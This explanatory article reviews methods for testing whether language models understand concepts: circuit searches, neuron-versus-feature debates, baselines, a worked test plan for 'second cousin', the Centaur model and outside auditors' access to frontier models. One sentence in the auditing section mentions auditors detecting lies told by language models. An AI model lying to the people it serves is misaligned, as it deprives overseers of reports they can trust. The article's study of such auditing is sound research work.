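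Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. A network's answer depends on the sum of a large number of contributions, and many different subsets of them add up to nearly the same total. The total doesn't have to be exact, because the right name only has to score higher than the wrong one.

A search this powerful may also assemble circuits that the full model doesn't rely on, much as a flexible map can perform a calculation that the network doesn't. Chen and colleagues think their circuits are active when the model runs normally, but a circuit's ability to do the task alone doesn't show how much it contributes when the rest of the model is running. A useful check would be to run the same search on an untrained copy of GPT-2. Either way, a tester who finds a single circuit should not call it *the* circuit for the task.

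### Why removing a part may change nothing

Chen and colleagues also found three connections that together produced the right name 86.7 per cent of the time when the rest of the model was disconnected. They then removed those three connections from the full model.

| Connections removed | Right name |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two of the three | 31.3–31.6% |
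| All three | 31.2% |

A tester who removed the three components one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Even together, the three aren't strictly necessary. When the researchers split the task into its two word orders and searched for a circuit for each, they found good circuits that used none of them.

Some parts of a model do very little until other parts are damaged, then take over, like the GPT-2 backups mentioned earlier. McGrath and colleagues (2023) saw similar compensation elsewhere and named it the hydra effect. If removing a part changes nothing, the model may not use that part, or a backup may have replaced it. To find out which, the tester can remove several candidate parts together, or swap in a different concept, as in the experiment that changed Texas to California.

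### Two mistaken arguments against understanding

Queloz and Beckmann describe two errors that people can make when they find out how a model works. The first, which they call the localisation fallacy, is to conclude that a model is doing a task without understanding because the sound circuit researchers found for that task is idle. This conclusion follows only if the model has no other sound circuit for the task.

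Llama uses 28 neurons to add numbers and months. If they were inactive while the model worked out a bill, the model might be guessing or adding in some other way. A developer who monitored only those neurons would raise a false alarm in the second case. To find out which, someone would have to examine what the model did instead.

The second error, the heuristic exclusion fallacy, is to conclude that a model doesn't understand a task because it uses a simple rule of thumb. For example, Claude's two rough methods for adding 36 and 59 gave the exact total together, although neither could have alone. The same conclusion is often fair with people. A pupil who adds whenever a problem says "more" and subtracts whenever it says "less" probably doesn't understand the problem.

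In the film-review model, by contrast, the crude rule about actors' names often overrode more reliable parts of the model. The tester therefore needs to check whether the rest of the model makes up for a rule's weaknesses, ideally with cases where the rule alone would give the wrong answer.

These two warnings show that certain evidence against understanding is weak, but they are not evidence for understanding. Someone who suggests that another circuit may be responsible for the behavior still has to find that circuit.

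### Features or neurons?

A tester has to decide what a circuit's parts are before tracing it. The attribution graphs described earlier use features learned by a second network, with corrections wherever the features fall short. Queloz and Beckmann point out that researchers can't interpret these corrections. If most of the input to a feature for visual disturbances came from corrections, the graph couldn't show whether that feature depended on a diagnosis. Anthropic's *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* also warns that some of what its tools show may not reflect what happens in the model.

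In 2026, several groups argued for going back to the model's own neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features from sparse autoencoders, and used neurons to trace circuits. This approach doesn't need a second network, so it avoids the errors that network would introduce.

The usual objection to using single neurons as evidence of concepts is that one neuron can respond to unrelated things. In a famous example, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took this as evidence of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. In October 2026 Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence.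 According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata's explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. The last layer of that model had seemed almost impossible to interpret. Cammarata reports that at least 99 per cent of its neurons are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data.

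A month later, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron in a language model and what the neuron adds to the model's calculation. They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of cases. One neuron in Llama pushes the model towards the word "John", both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention "John".

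This neuron has a clear function, but that function concerns a label. The tool and the Gospel writer have little in common except the name, so a tester who saw the neuron active in both questions would be wrong to conclude that the model connects the two subjects. Even a unit that is easy to interpret may represent either a concept or a word, so the tester still has to vary one while keeping the other the same.

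Other researchers doubt that neurons will make models much easier to understand. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the essay's technical companion, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that relatively few neurons matter at any one time. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) notes that these results came from one model, and measures how many neurons each of 23 models has to keep on each token for its predictions to get only slightly worse. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is easy to read, a full account of one token still gets much longer as models grow.

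Neither features nor neurons are clearly better for practical uses. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Finding the same dependency with both features and neurons is better evidence than finding it with either alone, because the two methods are unlikely to share every fault.

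### Structures nobody thought to look for

A tester who starts with a dependency graph will look for the concepts on it. That is a good way to confirm a hypothesis, but the network may use a sound method that isn't on any graph the tester has considered.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Researchers found that it treats each number as an angle on a circle. With 113 equal steps around the circle, 110 is at about 350.4 degrees and 5 is at about 15.9 degrees. Together they make about 366.4 degrees, one full turn plus 6.4 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network therefore gets the remainder without subtracting 113. A tester who looked only for an ordinary sum, followed by a step that subtracts 113 when the sum is too large, could miss this method.

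The network cannot easily read a position precisely from one circle, so it uses several that turn at different speeds. The faster ones give sharper readings but also fit some wrong answers. When the network combines the circles, the wrong answers largely cancel and the right one stands out. A tester who searched for "the sum before subtraction" might well have found nothing, and might then have concluded that the network had only memorised its answers.

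Knowing about this method can create a new, equally misleading expectation. Researchers expected Llama to add months on a circle of twelve, but it used ordinary addition. It did this with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, which suits decimal numbers.

A failed search shows only that the model doesn't appear to use the structure that the search could have detected. If the model also answers unfamiliar questions correctly, it is reasonable to look again without a fixed hypothesis, for example by tracing backwards from the answer to whatever contributed to it.

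### Baselines against false findings

Testers would catch many false findings if they ran the same analysis on a case where it should fail. The table lists a suggested baseline for each of several common claims.

| Claim | Baseline | If the baseline does as well |
|---|---|---|
| An alignment map matches the network to a hypothesis | Train a map of the same kind on an untrained network | The map may be doing the work |
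| A probe or map finds a concept | Shuffle the labels so that they mark an invented concept | It may be memorising examples |
| Adding a direction to the activations changes the answer | Add a random direction of the same size | Any disturbance may have that effect |
| A circuit can do the task alone | Run the same search on an untrained network | The search may be able to build such a circuit anywhere |

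For "second cousin", a tester could choose pairs of people at random and call them "dax cousins". If a map can find dax cousins in the network as easily as second cousins, then finding second cousins is no evidence that the network has the concept. Hewitt and Liang's random word tags serve the same purpose, and Sutter and colleagues note that others have since applied the idea to interchange interventions. The taxi study used random intersections as a baseline for its edits to the activations. They did much worse than the correct intersections, which shows that the content of the edit mattered.

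The baseline has to get the same amount of searching as the real test, or the comparison will be biased toward the real test. The result should be judged by how far the trained network beats the untrained one, not as pass or fail. An untrained network scrambles its input but usually preserves the information in it, so even a modest probe may do better than guessing. For circuits, the tester should also repeat the search from different starting points, because a baseline can't reveal that the trained model contains many equally good circuits.

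### How far do the methods reach?

Most of the detailed results come from small or old models. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models.

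In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain models completely, but now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Queloz and Beckmann think a tester can judge whether a model understands something without a complete account of the model. To test its understanding of second cousins, for example, the tester only needs to examine how it handles family relationships. They also give reasons to expect larger models to form more general methods rather than just memorise more. For instance, a larger model has room for circuits that handle rare tasks, while a small model may only have room for common ones. But an expectation about large models in general can't replace a test of one concept in one model. With current methods,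 that test will usually cover only a few prompts, so it supports weaker claims about how widely the understanding extends than thousands of behavioural questions would.

Structural tests are still becoming more necessary, even though they can mislead. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. For those problems, a tester who reads only the model's text has less and less evidence to work with.

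## How can the tests be combined for one concept?

To reach a verdict on one concept, a tester has to decide what each kind of result is evidence of. A behavioural test can miss a sound method that the model applies unreliably, and a structural test can find a method that the model doesn't use.

Queloz and Beckmann base their answer on what they call sound circuitry. This is any combination of features, connections and circuits whose parts correspond to what matters in the subject, and which would give right answers if it were active and determined the output. For "second cousin", their conditions become four questions:

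- Does the model contain a structure that matches how family relationships depend on one another?
- Does a question about Ada and Ben activate it?
- Does the model apply it to the right people, and does the result determine the answer?
- For which families, and under which conditions of use (such as how many reasoning tokens the model gets), does all of this hold?

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish how strongly the circuitry controls the model's behaviour from the circuitry's quality, which they call "depth". (This is different from the number of levels a test covers on a dependency graph.) Imagine two models that each get 80 per cent of questions about second cousins right. One always calls two relatives of the same generation second cousins. The other has the correct rule but loses track of people in large families. Queloz and Beckmann would recommend different remedies for them. The first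 model needs more basic training to learn a better rule, while the second may need only further training in using the rule it has, or more reasoning tokens.

### Does the model have to work like a person?

Researchers can also combine the evidence into a score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) does this for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices so well that its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. The paper assesses Centaur with a rubric called the Minimal Cognitive Grid, which covers how closely a system's workings follow theories of human thought, how many kinds of ability it has, and how well its performance matches people's.

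They apply the grid to a game called the two-step task. The player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its own planet but goes to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. The player then trades with one of the two aliens on that planet and gets either treasure or junk. Suppose a rocket goes to the other rocket's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who thinks about where the rockets go will switch to the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet, while a player who only repeats choices that led to treasure will pick the same rocket again.

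Da Pelo and colleagues list four requirements for playing as people do. The player must update its estimates after each reward, plan using the rockets' usual destinations, remember the first choice until the reward arrives, and have a memory as limited as a person's. They credit Centaur only with remembering the first choice, which gives it 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scores 0.37 for generality and 0.96 for performance, and structure counts for half of the total:

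0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

The structure score is based on Centaur's general design, not on an examination of its activations. Da Pelo and colleagues gave it no credit for planning because it has no explicit mechanism for combining the rockets' destinations with the value of reaching them. But researchers found a map in the taxi model even though nobody had built one into it. An interchange intervention would be a better way to test whether Centaur plans this way.

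Da Pelo and colleagues also tested whether other systems could predict people's choices as well as Centaur. They let five general-purpose models, with no training on the experiments, retrieve information about the game. The score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the system gave to the person's choice, so lower is better. The last column gives the constant probability that would produce the same score.

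| System | Average −log *p* | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with retrieval | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 with retrieval | 0.55 | 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, rewards withheld | 0.67 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, rewards withheld | 0.69 | 50% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

Llama 4 Maverick was the only one of the five not significantly worse than Centaur. The comparison is rough because the researchers had to estimate the five models' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times.

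The rows with rewards withheld show a bigger problem. The information the models retrieved included which aliens would give treasure on the current turn, which the human players couldn't know before choosing. Without it, the two retested models did little better than guessing. So the experiment doesn't show that general-purpose models can match Centaur on equal terms. It does support the paper's main argument in another way, because these systems predicted people's choices fairly well using information the players didn't have. A good fit to human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system chooses the way people do.

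Resemblance to brain activity was also easy to produce. When asked to predict activity in 14 brain regions during the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave patterns that had an average correlation of 0.93 with people's. But the instructions included an example pattern, which the model may largely have repeated.

Other researchers have raised similar doubts about Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's next choices well when it has their earlier ones, but struggles to behave like a person when it must make all the choices itself. One possible reason is that it relies on the earlier choices and ignores the task. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes how to check this by removing the instructions, the stimuli or the feedback from the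 prompt. According to *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), researchers can still use Centaur's simulated choices to discover theories that also hold for people, at least on tasks close to those it was trained on.

The grid is better suited to testing claims about how people think than to deciding whether a model understands second cousins. A model that kept track of five hundred relatives would lose marks for its inhuman memory, although understanding second cousins doesn't require a limited memory. Queloz and Beckmann's conditions require the model's method to be sound, whether or not people use it. Listing the structural requirements before scoring them, as the grid does, is still good practice. So is reporting structure and performance separately, because a total of 0.42 hides the gap between 0.17 and 0.96.

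### A test plan for "second cousin"

A tester who has not yet chosen a concept could begin with the quick screening method in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026). It uses a sparse autoencoder to measure how active each concept is in each benchmark question, then averages the model's marks with more weight on the questions where the concept is more active. Suppose a family-relationship feature has activity 3, 1 and 0 on three questions, and the model gets only the first one wrong. Its ordinary score is 67 per cent, but its score for that concept is (3 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 1)/4, or 25 per cent. The low score suggests where to look, but it doesn't show that the concept caused the mistake. The method also can't detect a weakness in a concept that the autoencoder has no feature for.

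The plan below uses the family from the earlier example, with the right answers in bold. Rosa and Otto have two children, Carl and Dora. Carl's daughter Edith is Ada's mother, and Dora's son Frank is Ben's father. A real test would need hundreds of invented families.

| | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | Each person's grandparents and great-grandparents | Each person's grandparents, and the grandparents' parents | Who is whose parent |
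| Ordinary question | Are Ada and Ben second cousins? **Yes** | Are Ada and Ben second cousins? **Yes** | How are Ada and Ben related? **Second cousins** |
| Renamed version | The lists are headed "tarns" and "velds", with a key to what these mean. **Yes** | Random strings replace the names. **Yes** | The people become manuscripts, and a copy's "parent" is the manuscript it was copied from. **Second cousins** |
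| Changed rule | Second cousins must share exactly one great-grandparent. **No** | Only a grandmother's parents count as great-grandparents. **No** | Only a mother's parents count as grandparents. **Not second cousins** |

Each changed rule alters the concept added at that level. At depth 1, Ada and Ben fail the new rule because they share both Rosa and Otto. At depth 2, Ada is descended from Rosa and Otto through her grandfather, so they no longer count as her great-grandparents. At depth 3, Dora is the mother of Ben's father, so she no longer counts as Ben's grandparent, which breaks the link to Rosa and Otto.

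A model that answers "no" whenever a rule looks strange would get all three right, so each question needs a partner whose answer is "yes". At depth 1, for example, the tester could make Dora a half-sister of Carl, so that Ada and Ben share only Rosa. The ordinary questions need partners too, such as one about Ada and Frank, who are first cousins once removed. The tester should also add an easy check on each new rule, such as whether Rosa still counts as Ada's great-grandparent.

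For the structural tests, the tester copies an internal state from one question into another. The plan adds Hugo, who is not related to Ada, and Gus, who is Edith's brother. Hugo's grandmother is Ivy, whose parents are Max and Nell.

| Depth | Question and normal answer | State copied in | Predicted answer | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are Ada and Hugo second cousins? No | "They share a great-grandparent", from a question about two first cousins | **Yes** | Copy "they share a grandparent" instead. **No** |
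| 2 | Are Ada and Hugo second cousins? No | Dora's parents, in place of Ivy's | **Yes** | Copy an unrelated woman's parents instead. **No** |
| 3 | How are Ada and Ben related? Second cousins | Frank's parent (Dora), in place of Edith's (Carl) | **First cousins** | Make the same change to Gus's parent. **Second cousins** |

The depth 1 test uses the fact that first cousins share great-grandparents as well as grandparents. If the tester asks whether two first cousins are second cousins, the answer is "no", and it is also "no" for Ada and Hugo. The model should answer "yes" only if it combines "they share a great-grandparent" from the question about first cousins with "they share no grandparent" from the question about Ada and Hugo. A "yes" is therefore hard to explain as a copy of either original answer.

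At depth 2, the text still says that Ivy's parents are Max and Nell, so a model that only looks for names repeated in the text would still answer "no". A model that uses its internal record of Ivy's parents should answer "yes", because Carl and Ivy now have the same parents in that record, which makes Ada and Hugo second cousins. The answer should be the same whether the model works through siblings and first cousins or through great-grandparents, so the test doesn't penalise either route. To find out which route the model takes, the tester would have to check whether its representation of Hugo's great-grandparents has changed too.

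All of this assumes that the tester has found the right states to copy. The search for them needs its own baselines, such as an untrained network, and the tester should confirm the results on families not used in the search. A reasoning model may also keep some steps in its written reasoning instead of its activations. The tester can have it answer without writing out its reasoning, or change the written steps as well as the activations.

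### How to read the results

The tester should decide what counts as a pass before seeing any results. Suppose the model has to answer 90 per cent of the behavioural questions correctly and give the predicted answer after 80 per cent of the interventions. The invented figures below illustrate four possible outcomes at depth 3.

| Illustrative outcome | Behavioural questions right | Predicted answer after intervention | Answer changed by control |
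|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 96% | 88% | 2% |
| Both fail | 47% | 5% | 4% |
| Only behaviour passes | 95% | 6% | 3% |
| Only structure passes | 58% | 86% | 3% |

If both pass, the tester can claim that the model has grounded understanding of "second cousin" to depth 3, within a stated scope. The claim might read: "In invented families of up to forty people, with up to 2,000 reasoning tokens, the model works out who is a second cousin from facts about parents." That claim would not cover larger families or explaining the concept to a child.

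If the model fails both tests, nobody should rely on it for this task. It might still contain a good method that neither test brought out, but the tester has no evidence of one. The next step is to look at the results at depths 1 and 2. A model that passes both tests there can use the rules for "second cousin" and "great-grandparent", and starts to fail when it has to work out who the grandparents are.

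When a model passes only the behavioural tests, it may be using a shortcut that happens to suit the test families, or a sound method in a form the tester didn't look for. To help separate these explanations, the tester could add unusual families, such as ones with half-siblings, people who marry their cousins, or cousins forty years apart in age. If the score drops sharply, a shortcut is more likely. If it doesn't, the tester should trace back from the answer to see what the model does use.

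The last outcome can occur because the interventions are informative only on questions that the model normally answers correctly, and these might all be about small families. The model would then have a sound method that it applies unreliably to large families, like the taxi model on long rides. The tester could allow more reasoning tokens, or put the relationships the model has already worked out back in the prompt, and see whether the score for large families rises. Until it does, the model is no more reliable for a user than any other that gets 58 per cent right.

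All of these interpretations depend on the controls. If changing Gus's parent altered the answer 40 per cent of the time, the interventions would mostly measure how easily the model's answers change.

### What can a tester conclude from answers alone?

Most testers can't carry out the interventions on a commercial model. Queloz and Beckmann recommend that they try difficult new cases, make changes that should matter and changes that shouldn't, and compare different abilities. For "second cousin", this means using all of the first table, then asking the model to explain the concept, invent a family containing second cousins, and find the mistake in a wrong answer.

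These tests can support a strong claim about reliability. If the tester draws 300 families at random from a stated range and the model gets every one right, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of the families in that range. The result is much weaker evidence about families outside the range, because it doesn't show which method the model used.

A model's mistakes can hint at its method. A model that regularly calls Ada and Frank second cousins probably has the wrong rule. If its mistakes are scattered, become more common in large families and disappear when it has more reasoning tokens, it more likely has the right rule but applies it unreliably. Some developers let users write the beginning of a model's reasoning, so a tester could insert the statement that Edith is Dora's daughter and see whether the model answers that Ada and Ben are first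 cousins. This test is weaker than an internal intervention because a careful model might detect that the statement contradicts the question and correct it.

The value of access to a model's internals depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors and varied their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could access. More queries and larger auditors helped most in testing whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Access to internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. For detecting lies by four language models, access to one hidden layer was crucial, but access to more layers was not.

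Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. That may apply to some questions about understanding, such as how often a model confuses second cousins with first cousins once removed. But their auditors read the models' internal states without changing them. Extra queries would not let a tester change how a model internally represents Ivy's parents while leaving the text the same.

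### Who has access in late 2026?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, from grey-box access, which adds information such as written reasoning, token probabilities or some activations. The interventions in the plan would normally need white-box access, which covers all the activations and parameters. In January 2026 the paper described outsiders' access to internals as highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that outside evaluators often get days rather than weeks to work.

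A few organisations have since gained more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Such access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the pace of research and not understanding, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

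In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. OpenAI says the assessments cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so testing whether a model understands a particular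 concept would be a different project.

Developers could publish such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Queloz and Beckmann write that these reports increasingly identify features and circuits and show that changing them alters the model's behaviour in predictable ways. They name no card that uses this evidence to establish that a model understands a particular concept, but they say future cards might certify such understanding. For now, a tester without a developer's cooperation can run the whole plan only on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.
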